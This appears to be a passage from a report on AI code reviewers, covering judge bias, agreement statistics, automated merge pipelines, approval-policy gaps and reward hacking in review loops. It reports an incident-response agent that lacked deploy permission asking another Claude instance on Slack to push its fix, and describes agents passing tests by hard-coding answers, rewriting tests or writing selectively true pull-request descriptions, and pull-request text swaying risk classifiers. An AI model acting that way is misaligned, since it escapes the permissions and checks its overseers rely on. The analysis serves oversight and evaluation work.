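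Irrelevant cues in the prompt can also change an AI judge's verdict on the same code. In *Bias in the Loop* (April 2026), Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard gave AI judges pairs of answers to coding tasks, one good and one bad, and added cues to the prompt that had nothing to do with quality. A distracting cue cut the accuracy of a GPT-based judge on test-writing tasks from 77.5% to 62.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Two small open Qwen models were also easy to sway. Cues that favoured the right answer raised accuracy, so a judge can score well on a benchmark because of how the researchers worded the prompt. In a real pull request, the author writes the description, so a coding agent could use it to sway an AI reviewer towards approval.

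### What agreement with experts can prove

Many studies measure an AI judge by how often it agrees with people. *ProjDevBench* (February 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build whole programs, uses an AI judge to check whether each program breaks the rules of its task. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.710.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If 95% of changes are sound, two reviewers who each approve 95% of them at random will agree about 90% of the time. The formula is

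κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share to expect if both sides gave their usual mix of answers at random. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The ProjDevBench figures imply that p_e was about 0.49, so chance left 51 percentage points to gain and the judge gained 36 of them, or 71%.

*High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) unintentionally shows why correcting agreement for chance matters. The study asked two models to choose the better version in each of 146 pairs of code from before and after refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with the human answer in 91.8% of pairs and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%. But the human answer was always the tidied version, and the prompt always put that version second, so a program that always chose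 the second version would have scored 100%. Because the human answers never varied, the agreement expected by chance equals the agreement observed, and kappa between either model and the people is zero.

Amorim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 between the two models, but the value calculated from their own counts is about 0.09. The models agreed on 115 of the 146 pairs, or 78.8%, and would have agreed on 76.6% by chance, given how often each model gave each answer.

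Even a correct and high kappa doesn't show that an AI judge has a low miss rate on rare, serious defects. Suppose experts examine 1,000 changes and find faults in 500, and the judge disagrees with them on 148. Agreement is then 85.2% and kappa is about 0.70, similar to the ProjDevBench results. Now suppose ten of the faulty changes contain a defect as costly as paying every refund twice. The judge could catch all ten or miss all ten, and neither figure would change as long as its total errors stayed the same. A defect that both the experts and the judge miss also counts as agreement.

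Human review is also an inconsistent standard. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, compared test results with the decisions of maintainers, the developers who decide what enters a project. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones without knowing who had written each. The projects had already merged all 47 human-written patches, but the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them.

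Not all of that 32% was error. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, and the changes were old. On average, they rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to ready, so many of the disputes were probably over final details. Still, the figure means that an AI reviewer could disagree with one maintainer's decision about as often as another maintainer would.

METR adjusted for this inconsistency and still found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, bugs and damage to other code. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and each model had one attempt with no feedback, so newer agents may do better. The result is evidence against relying on a test suite alone, but METR didn't test AI reviewers, so it doesn't show whether they would have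 objected to the same patches.

### What company figures leave out

Companies that use AI reviewers every day have far more data than any benchmark, but they mostly publish figures about the comments their reviewers make. When Anthropic launched its review product in March 2026, it reported that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure concerns precision, the share of reported problems that are real. It doesn't measure recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer reports, because engineers can only mark comments that the reviewer made. A reviewer that reported only one of 100 real bugs, and made no false reports, would have perfect precision but miss 99% of the bugs.

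The rise in substantive comments after the company adopted the product has the same limit, because the AI reviewer may catch more defects than people did, comment more readily, or both.

Even precision is hard to estimate from these figures, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers in 300 open-source projects adopted only 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, a much lower share than for human suggestions. This adoption rate doesn't measure precision either, because a developer may reject a correct suggestion that isn't worth the effort.

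In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, estimates that the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and missed the rest. Unlike most bugs in a benchmark, these mattered. But they had also escaped whatever review the company had at the time, so, as with the Linux bugs, the figure can't show whether AI or human reviewers catch more overall. Anthropic's review agents can look up information about past incidents, and Clinton doesn't say whether the test prevented this. Anthropic keeps human review for regulated and "truly critical" code.

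OpenAI has explained why it accepts more misses. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that the company trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They gave up some recall for precision because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. In their view, a comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

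P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the reviewer suspects a bug with a 20% chance of being real. Checking it costs $10 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm costs another $20 in lost trust. If the bug would cost the shop $100, commenting is worth −$6 (0.2 × 100 − 10 − 0.8 × 20), so the reviewer should stay silent. If the bug would pay out $100,000 in false refunds, commenting is worth $19,974. A confidence threshold that suits a help page is therefore too high for the refund function. A reviewer tuned to keep ordinary developers happy will report too few suspected bugs in high-stakes code unless someone changes its instructions, which OpenAI allows.

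Trębacz and colleagues measured recall only on problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out any defect that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed. Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on human code. In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human pull requests. The researchers say that merged changes have needed fewer follow-up fixes but give no number, and they warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

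### When agents act on the comments

A false alarm usually wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, but it can also lead to changes in correct code if an agent acts on every comment without a person checking them. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* describes an April 2026 experiment in which one agent wrote a fix, an AI reviewer commented on it and another agent revised it. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. Review made no significant difference to the average score.

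The AI company also checked whether the reviewer's comments could damage working code, using 15 fixes by Claude Opus that already passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight of them. Six of its findings were requests for more tests, and two were about possible errors. After an agent acted on the comments, one of the 15 fixes no longer passed.

In one case Imbue describes, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding. When one test then failed, Sonnet decided the failure was unrelated to its change. Imbue calls this overreach. Longer review comments made it worse. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after full comments, compared with 19 after summaries. Telling Sonnet to fix only what it was confident about removed the worst failures.

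Review helped in other cases. When Opus added a feature to a tool for managing servers, its code passed 22 of 23 tests. The reviewer found two problems, and every version of the revising agent then passed all 23. Imbue also found improvements that no test measured, such as removing repeated work, so an unchanged average doesn't mean review had no value.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) points to the same risk with a different reviewer, GitHub's Copilot. In November 2026, Copilot reviewed pull requests, and agents running Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models responded. Copilot's comments did not significantly raise the share of defects that the agents repaired. On five pull requests with nothing to repair, both models edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Those edits didn't necessarily break anything, but someone or something would then have to check each one.

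### Judgements that no test can settle

Reviewers also decide whether a change is a good idea, and there may be no test that shows who was right. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that developers write to guide coding agents. These files contain rules and advice, so a reviewer has to judge whether each rule is true and still needed, and whether any are missing. In November 2026, three AI reviewers recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. About 19% of AI comments were about formatting, compared with 3% of human comments. People were far more likely to notice that something was missing.

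The scoring was strict, since an AI reviewer had to raise the same concern as a person, in the same direction. Human judgments again served as the correct answers, and the test used instruction files rather than code. Still, the weakness resembles the one Zhang and colleagues found in design and documentation. A missing gift-card rule in the shop's refund policy is this kind of problem, because nothing in the code looks wrong.

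Research proposals are even harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then rescored the proposals. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the scorers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with those researchers' choices 77% of the time.

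These figures are uncertain because, with only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Human agreement was 53% before discussion and filtering, and was high only after the researchers had removed the hard cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had shown its best, because people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable had reasoned only briefly and without web search.

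Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance when judging research proposals, even though both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents. A model that does well as an agent may still be a poor judge of work that no test can check.

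## How pipelines merge code without a human reviewer

AI reviewers miss many defects, but some companies already merge changes that no second person has read. They rely on a series of automated checks, each of which can miss things, and on undoing mistakes quickly. The fullest public account comes from the Claude Code team at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 90% of the product's code.

### The Claude Code team's pipeline

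The first checks happen before anyone opens a pull request. As Wang explains, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, which searches the code for suspicious or untidy patterns. A second agent then reads the changed lines without having seen the conversation in which the first agent wrote them, so it is less likely to share the first agent's assumptions. By the time a colleague looks at a change, Claude has usually reviewed and corrected it at least once.

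Once the pull request is open, tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity. A separate security review follows. An unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge.

A classifier then reads the change and assigns it a risk tier, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The team never counts an agent's approval as a person's. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, whatever the tier. These include billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated tests, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process. A billing mistake costs customers money, a broken updater could prevent the team from sending out the repair, and an agent that can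 edit the test configuration could switch off the checks on its own work.

Approved changes go into a merge queue, which reruns the checks with each change applied to the latest version of the codebase. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. New features start behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get them first, then users who have chosen the "latest" version, and finally users of the "stable" version. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems, and can turn off the flag, revert the change or fix the bug with another change.

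These last steps limit the damage only if someone notices the bug quickly. If the online shop released its refund fix to 1% of customers first, it would notice a crash within minutes, but a function that overpaid by a few cents might reach every customer before anyone complained.

The team also had to limit the number of review rounds. One pull request went through more than fifty overnight, paddo reports, and the reviewer now stops after three and sends the change back to its author to rethink. In March 2026, Anthropic put the average cost of a review by its public product at $15 to $25, so fifty rounds at that price would cost $750 to $1,250. More rounds don't always improve the code. In paddo's own pipeline, which has no limit, agents kept finding refund bugs in one large pull request, and some may have come from the previous round's fixes.

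The pipeline does less for the other purposes of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That is probably true of any large program, but when a colleague read every change, at least two people understood each part when it was written.

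### An approval policy and its gaps

Other companies can now buy tools for building a similar pipeline. GitHub's AI reviewer has been able to give approvals that count towards the number a project requires since September 1, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, administrators choose which files it covers, and new edits cancel an approval.

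Anthropic followed on November 23 with Claude Ship, a set of three agents. Code Review looks for problems. PR Steward fixes failed checks and handles review comments, but it can't approve or merge anything, as Cornelißen notes in *Claude Ship* (2026). Claude Approvals, still in beta, works out who has to approve a change and can approve some changes itself.

A team writes its approval rules in a policy file that sits in the codebase. The online shop's might look like this:

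```yaml
version: 1
mode: enforce
rules:
  - purpose: "Refund code needs a second person."
    paths: ["refunds/**"]
    verdict:
      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
  - purpose: "Claude can approve help pages."
    paths: ["help/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
```

Each rule lists the files it covers, what Claude may do and how many people must approve a change. Under the first rule, Claude can comment on refund code but can't approve it, and one person other than the author must approve it. Under the second, Claude can approve a help page. If a pull request touches both folders, the stricter rule applies. Claude never approves a file that no rule covers.

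The second rule seems to require Claude and one person, but a help page could merge after only its author had read it. By default, the author of a pull request fills a seat without doing anything, so `seats: 1` requires nobody else. The rule also doesn't make Claude's approval depend on Code Review, so Claude could approve a page that no agent had reviewed. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the product's documentation, warns about both problems and several others:

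| Setting | Possible result |
|---|---|
| `seats: 1` | The author fills the only seat, so no second person looks |
| `seats: 0` | A change written by a bot merges and no person ever sees it |
| `claude: approves` with no condition | Claude approves code that no agent has reviewed |
| A GitHub rule that requires one approval | Claude's approval counts as that one |
| Approvals is not a required check in GitHub | A change merges even if the policy's conditions are unmet |

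The risk grows if the team has also set GitHub to merge changes automatically once they meet the conditions. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic itself warns this can merge changes nobody has read.

Anthropic recommends starting in observe mode, in which the tool only reports what the policy would have decided. In *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (roughly, "observe mode doesn't mean zero side effects"), ryanvale (2026) points out that even in this mode, adding a policy file can stop automatic Code Reviews, usually when the policy covers every file in a pull request and none of its rules requests Code Review. GitHub also treats the observe-mode check as passing, so green ticks don't prove that anything read the code.

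Mawer (2026), in a critique also called *Claude Approvals*, objects most strongly to an Anthropic starter policy that lets a change merge with one seat and Claude's approval whenever Code Review passes. Under this policy, an author and an AI reviewer can together merge almost anything. The tool always requires a person for changes to its own policy files and a few others, but not for changes to the files that instruct coding agents or configure automated tests. Anthropic's `/ship` command, which opens a pull request for a developer, is stricter and won't commit changes to many of those files, as Osmani explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026).

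A merge policy can depend on how a model classifies a change, for example by risk. Anthropic warns that the text of a pull request can influence that classification and so reduce the number of people required. Mawer therefore proposes letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. Vercel tuned its risk model on the same reasoning, that an unnecessary review does less harm than a missing one.

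The Claude Code team doesn't follow Mawer's rule, because its classifier can reduce the number of required human reviewers to zero outside the protected paths. Mawer's rule would still let a team skip human review, but only based on facts such as which files a change touches. That would probably save less time, since a harmless edit to a sensitive file would still wait for a person. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that customers use a setting that requires approval from a code owner.

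All these rules depend on GitHub being able to tell people from agents, which it can't always do. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines merges at a financial technology startup where the researcher was running many Claude Code sessions at once. From October 3, all 263 changes merged by non-bot accounts had passed their checks and had an approval from an account other than the change author's. But 71 of them (27%) rested only on approvals that an agent had submitted through the researcher's account. GitHub records which account approved a change but not whether a person made the decision, so a policy that requires a human approver would have accepted all 71.

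### StrongDM's software factory

Some teams have gone further than the Claude Code team. StrongDM, whose software controls who can log in to servers and databases, set up a three-person AI team in July 2025 to build software without writing any code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) writes that the team's two rules forbid people from writing code and from reviewing it.

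The team started with ordinary tests but found they were not enough. A coding agent can pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returns "true". If the tests are in the same codebase, it can also rewrite them to match its code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, and McCarthy compares them to the holdout data that researchers keep back when training a model.

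Agents write code and run it through the scenarios until the results are good enough. A language model helps judge those results, because much of the software itself contains AI and can respond acceptably in more than one way. The team calls its measure "satisfaction":

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs of all scenarios

Suppose the online shop runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the model judges 970 of the 1,000 runs satisfactory, which gives a satisfaction of 97%. All 30 failures could still come from the scenario in which a customer pays with a gift card, which would then fail 60% of the time. Before relying on the 97% figure, the shop would need to see the result for each scenario and decide which ones must never fail.

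StrongDM's software works with other companies' products, and testing against the real ones would be slow and sometimes dangerous. So the team built software that imitates six services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and test failures that it couldn't safely cause in a live service. But if a copy behaves differently from the original, StrongDM's software could pass every scenario and still fail for customers.

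In the factory, people apply their judgment to the scenarios instead of the code. Like ordinary tests, scenarios cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Hiding the scenarios does not rule out every way of gaming them. McCarthy gives no figures on defects, security problems or incidents, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how safe the results are.

### Agent-to-agent review at OpenAI

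A team at OpenAI allowed human review but stopped requiring it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line of the team's new internal product. Over five months, the team, which began with three engineers, merged about 1,500 pull requests and built a codebase of roughly a million lines.

An engineer describes a task, and Codex makes the change and reviews its own work. It then requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats the process until all the agent reviewers approve the change. It often merges the change itself. Codex is supposed to involve a person only when a decision needs human judgment.

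The team would have struggled to review everything by hand. The million lines were spread over 1,500 pull requests, an average of about 670 lines each. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, or more than 2,300 lines a day. Entropic Thoughts suggests a pace of about 300 lines a day for careful reading, and at that rate every engineer would have needed nearly eight full-time reviewers.

Instead, the team worked to make mistakes easier to detect automatically. Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, use it through a browser and read its logs. For a bug report, it records one video of the failure and another after the fix. Automated rules also limit which parts of the code may depend on which others. The engineers had been spending every Friday cleaning up poor code that agents had written, so they turned their preferences into written rules and had other agents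 look for violations. People can review most of the resulting clean-up changes in under a minute.

When a test fails only some of the time, engineers often have the pipeline rerun it instead of blocking the merge. This saves time if the test is unreliable, but the fault might be in the code. Suppose a bug makes a refund function pay twice in 20% of test runs. If one pass in two attempts is enough, the faulty function passes 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²).

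Lopopolo defends this approach by arguing that corrections take little effort while waiting holds up a lot of work, and adds that it would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code. But high output alone doesn't make mistakes easy to correct. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers, so most failures would have inconvenienced colleagues. A payments company could produce just as much code and still be unable to reverse its mistakes. Lopopolo says the approach has worked well so far, but nobody knows whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

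### Checks on the reviewers themselves

If nobody reads most changes, a company needs another way to check how good its AI reviewers are. Clinton says Anthropic's security team tests a new reviewer in "shadow mode", in which its comments go to people for approval until they trust it. The team also tries to slip malicious changes past the reviewer. Planting such changes is better than waiting for real incidents, because the testers know which changes are bad and can count how many get through.

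The Claude Code team also scores its reviewer on past incidents. According to paddo, every incident becomes a test case, and the team adopts a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score improves. This prevents the reviewer from getting worse on known failures without anyone noticing. The score can't measure failures that nobody has found, and a reviewer could improve it by raising more alarms indiscriminately.

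Once an AI reviewer is in use, Anthropic logs each of its approvals with the evidence and reasoning behind it. People check a sample of these approvals, taking more from risky code. The logs also feed the security team's attack detection system. The team treats its AI agents as a possible insider threat.

How well sampling works depends on which changes people check. Suppose AI reviewers approve 10,000 changes, ten of which contain serious defects, and people check 200 at random. The sample has an 18% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If all ten are among 500 changes to payment code, and people check 100 of those at random, the chance rises to about 90%. People still have to recognise the defect, and by then the change may already be in use. Sampling is therefore more useful for discovering that an AI reviewer has a problem than for stopping any particular bug.

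Clinton also describes an agent at Anthropic that reads the logs when a production system fails, finds the cause and sometimes drafts a fix. It can write documents and post in company chat channels, but it can't deploy code. After a model upgrade, the agent, unprompted, contacted another Claude instance on Slack that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt, which a defect check might have passed.

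The fix may have been good, but an agent without permission to deploy code had used its permission to send messages to get around that limit. An AI reviewer looking only for bugs would have had no reason to object, and the change might have merged if it had been in a tier that doesn't require human review. Clinton concluded that companies should limit what agents can access and do, including which other agents they can reach, rather than rely on instructions. Agents at Anthropic now routinely talk to each other on Slack, so the company has had to think carefully about each agent's identity and permissions.

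### What the revert figures can show

The Claude Code team reports that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests it merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is the best outcome evidence any of these teams has published, and it suggests that machines can do most of the reading without an obvious collapse in quality.

A lower share of reverted changes doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would rise by 20%. For example, 50 reverts among 1,000 changes (5%) would become 60 among 2,000 (3%). Both published figures are minimums, so the actual number could have risen by more than 20% or fallen. If merges doubled, the share would have to fall by half to keep the number of reverts constant. The share is a better measure of the average change's quality,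 but the number is closer to what users experience.

The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to quality. If developers split every change in two and later revert only the faulty half, the number of reverts stays the same but the share halves. Faulty changes also aren't always reverted right away. The team published its figures in mid-October, when September's changes had been in use for only a few weeks. Unless the team counted reverts over the same length of time after each merge, June's changes had more time to be reverted.

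A change that makes a product worse can take weeks to reverse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. Anthropic reversed one of them, a new default setting introduced on March 4, after 34 days.

A revert rate could miss another of the three altogether. On March 26, the team shipped a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of test, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. After users complained, engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and they released a fix on April 10. If they fixed the bug with a new change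 and left the original in place, a count of reverts would not include it. The count would also leave out a faulty feature that someone turned off with a flag.

The same bug weakens the case for human review, since people had read the code and missed it. When Anthropic later ran its AI reviewer on the faulty pull requests, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related codebases, while Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that newer models and more context help, but it is only one bug, and the engineers already knew it was there.

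Security flaws can stay hidden much longer, because the software works normally until someone attacks it. A review of paddo's own code found a flaw that let one user read another's files through a specially written file path. Ordinary users would never have noticed it, and nobody would have had a reason to revert the change. A team could merge many such flaws and still report a falling revert rate.

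Even a perfect count of harm would not show the effect of removing human reviewers. The Claude Code team moved most of the reading to machines and also invested heavily in making mistakes easy to undo. Over the same months, the models that wrote and reviewed the code may have improved, and the mix of work may have changed. Any of these other changes could have lowered the revert share by more than the loss of human reviewers raised it. Comparing changes that people reviewed with changes that they didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because the classifier sends the safest changes to the tier without human review.

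A team could find out by taking changes from the same risk tier and randomly assigning half of them to human review. If 1% of changes get reverted with human review and 1.2% without it, the team would need about 85,000 changes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Anthropic's main codebase received more than 30,000 changes a day at its September peak, so it could supply that many within a week or so if most were eligible. The online shop, at 10,000 changes a year, would need more than eight years.

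## What reward hacking is and how a review loop produces it

The pipelines at Anthropic and OpenAI return a rejected change to the agent that wrote it, and the agent revises it until the automated reviewers approve. Often the agent wins approval by fixing the fault, but it can also win approval with code that is still faulty, which is one form of reward hacking. An agent can do this without knowing it.

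### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare two ways of scoring an agent: the true reward, which captures what people want, and a proxy, which stands in for it. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

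J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. Suppose the online shop scores its coding agent by the share of ten tests that its refund function passes. The score is hackable if the agent could follow either of two policies. Under the first, it writes a general function that passes nine tests and gets 95% of customers' refunds right. Under the second, it writes a function that only returns the ten tests' expected answers, which passes every test but gets most real refunds wrong.

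Leaving things out of a proxy can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, changing which rooms it cleans can't both raise its reward and leave the house dirtier. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both other rooms, and the house ends up dirtier. Roughly, an omission is safe if the missing things together matter no more than the least important thing the proxy includes. An AI reviewer that checks style but not gift-card rules would not meet that condition, because a gift-card error can do far more harm than an untidy function.

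Omissions of this kind are no longer safe once the agent can follow any policy, including random ones. Leaving aside rewards that give every policy the same score, Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The proof is short for agents that can remember earlier steps. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. Suppose a third policy is worth a 40% chance of the best policy and a 60% chance of the worst by the true reward, but a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst by the proxy. A 50–50 mixture of the best and worst policies then beats it by the true reward but loses to it by the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. Any such disagreement has the same result, so the two measures must agree on every policy. The theorem still holds if the agent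 considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking, but a developer would still need a way to find it.

The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists, but not that training or revision will lead an agent to it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that in practice developers had usually managed to avoid it. Their definition also ignores how much the true rewards of two misranked policies differ. It counts harmless disagreements too, such as a dishwashing robot getting no reward for solving climate change, even if it could in principle do so. A human reviewer's approval is also a proxy, so the theorem doesn't show whether people or AI models make better reviewers.

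Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this standard for an unhackable proxy too restrictive. They first require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, since anyone who maximised a deliberately reversed score would also do damage, but nobody would call that score a proxy. The condition for hacking, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, is then

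J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

where π*_proxy is the policy that scores highest on the proxy and π_ref is the reference policy. For the shop, the reference could be the way its agent wrote code before anyone optimised it for approval. If optimising the agent for the AI reviewer's approval makes its code worse than that, the agent has hacked the reviewer. If the code gets better overall, it hasn't, even though a few faulty changes may have got through by gaming. Whether a whole system is being hacked and whether a single change is a hack are therefore separate matters.

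### Bugs, unclear instructions, sabotage and attacks

A single change involves a reward hack if the step that turned a rejection into an approval, or a low score into a high one, did not bring the code closer to what the evaluator was there to check.

An ordinary bug differs from reward hacking because it doesn't improve the agent's score. If an agent overlooks gift cards when writing a refund function and no test covers them, the function passes despite being wrong, but a correct function would have passed too.

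When a specification is ambiguous, people haven't settled what the evaluator should check. If a shop tells an agent to "refund the customer" and the agent gives cash for a purchase made with a gift card, it has chosen one reasonable reading, and the fault lies in the instructions. The agent is more to blame if it recognised that the shop probably wanted the money back on the card and chose cash because the tests accepted it.

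A saboteur wants to cause damage and needs approval to do it, whereas in a reward hack the damage is a side effect of getting a high score. An attack on the reviewer comes from an outsider who should have no say over the verdict but manipulates it to get harmful code accepted.

Any of these can produce the same lines of code, which do the same harm once they are in use, but the remedies differ. More tests would help against an accidental bug, whereas an agent that writes code just to pass the tests may do the same with the new ones.

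### Borderline cases

Suppose a visible test expects a $15 refund on an item priced at $20, and the agent writes a function that returns 15 whenever the price is 20. This is a clear hack, because the function passes by repeating the expected answer and would still refund $15 to a customer who had paid $18 for the same item. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces such cases to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so very different behaviours can get the same score, as this function and a correct one do.

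Code that handles cases one by one is a hack if it works only for the cases in the tests. But a function that looks up sales tax in a table of 50 rates is correct if those are all the rates there are.

A fix that silences an error is harder to classify. Suppose the refund function crashes when it can't find a payment record, and the agent changes it to catch the error and carry on. If the function now records the failure and queues the refund for a person to check, that is good design. If it returns zero without reporting the failure, the error count falls and the customer gets no money. That is a hack if someone was scoring the agent on the error count. Otherwise it may just be a bad habit, since human programmers write such code too. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines may be unable to tell whether it is a hack or a bad habit.

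In the third case, the agent misleads the reviewer through its pull request description, without altering the code. It has tried a gift-card refund and seen it fail, but the description mentions only the cases that work. Every sentence in the description is true, but the omission makes approval more likely without improving the change, so it fits the definition of reward hacking. An agent that never tried a gift card would have written the same description honestly. A reviewer could tell the two agents apart only from a record of their work, which many reviewers never see.

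Wang and colleagues sort reward hacks by what the agent exploits: surface features such as length and formatting, shortcuts that reach the expected answer without doing the work, blind spots in an evaluator's judgment, or the environment, as when an agent rewrites the tests. They expect that as models become more capable, they will move from exploiting surface features towards exploiting the environment.

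### Where optimisation pressure comes from

Optimisation pressure is the degree to which people or programs train models, or select or revise outputs, to raise an evaluator's score. Software teams apply it in at least four ways.

Training is the most familiar way a review loop produces reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an evaluator scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the evaluator favours long and confident explanations, the model will write more of them whether or not its code improves. Training can also distort the reviewer. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, and under their early scoring schemes it learned to manufacture alarming findings.

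Choosing among many candidates can exploit an evaluator's errors without any training. Suppose an agent can't solve a task, and each of its faulty attempts has a 10% chance of fooling the evaluator. If the evaluator's errors on different attempts are independent, an agent that makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one that passes, which it then submits. This can happen even if the agent tries its best every time and never intends to deceive the evaluator.

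Revising code until the reviewer approves it works similarly over time. The loop ends at the first approval, whether the code became sound or the reviewer made a mistake.

Engineers also add pressure toward reward hacking when they adjust a coding agent's instructions and keep the version that gets the most approvals. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and the AI reviewer passes 30% of faulty changes and 90% of sound ones, approving 780 in total. One new set of instructions makes the agent more careful and halves the number of faulty changes. Another makes its descriptions more persuasive, so the reviewer passes 60% of faulty changes and still passes 90% of sound ones. Both raise the total to 840, so engineers can't tell from approvals alone which set reduced the number of faulty changes.

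| Instructions | Faulty changes written | Changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 780 | 60 |
| More careful | 100 | 840 | 30 |
| More persuasive | 200 | 840 | 120 |

An engineer who looks only at the approval rate sees two equal improvements, although one lets through four times as many faults as the other. The coding agent in this example has no information about the reviewer.

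### Resubmitting until something passes

If each review independently passes a faulty change with probability p, and the agent resubmits it k times without fixing the fault, the chance that it gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of passing one review | Within 3 rounds | Within 10 rounds | Within 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 99.5% |

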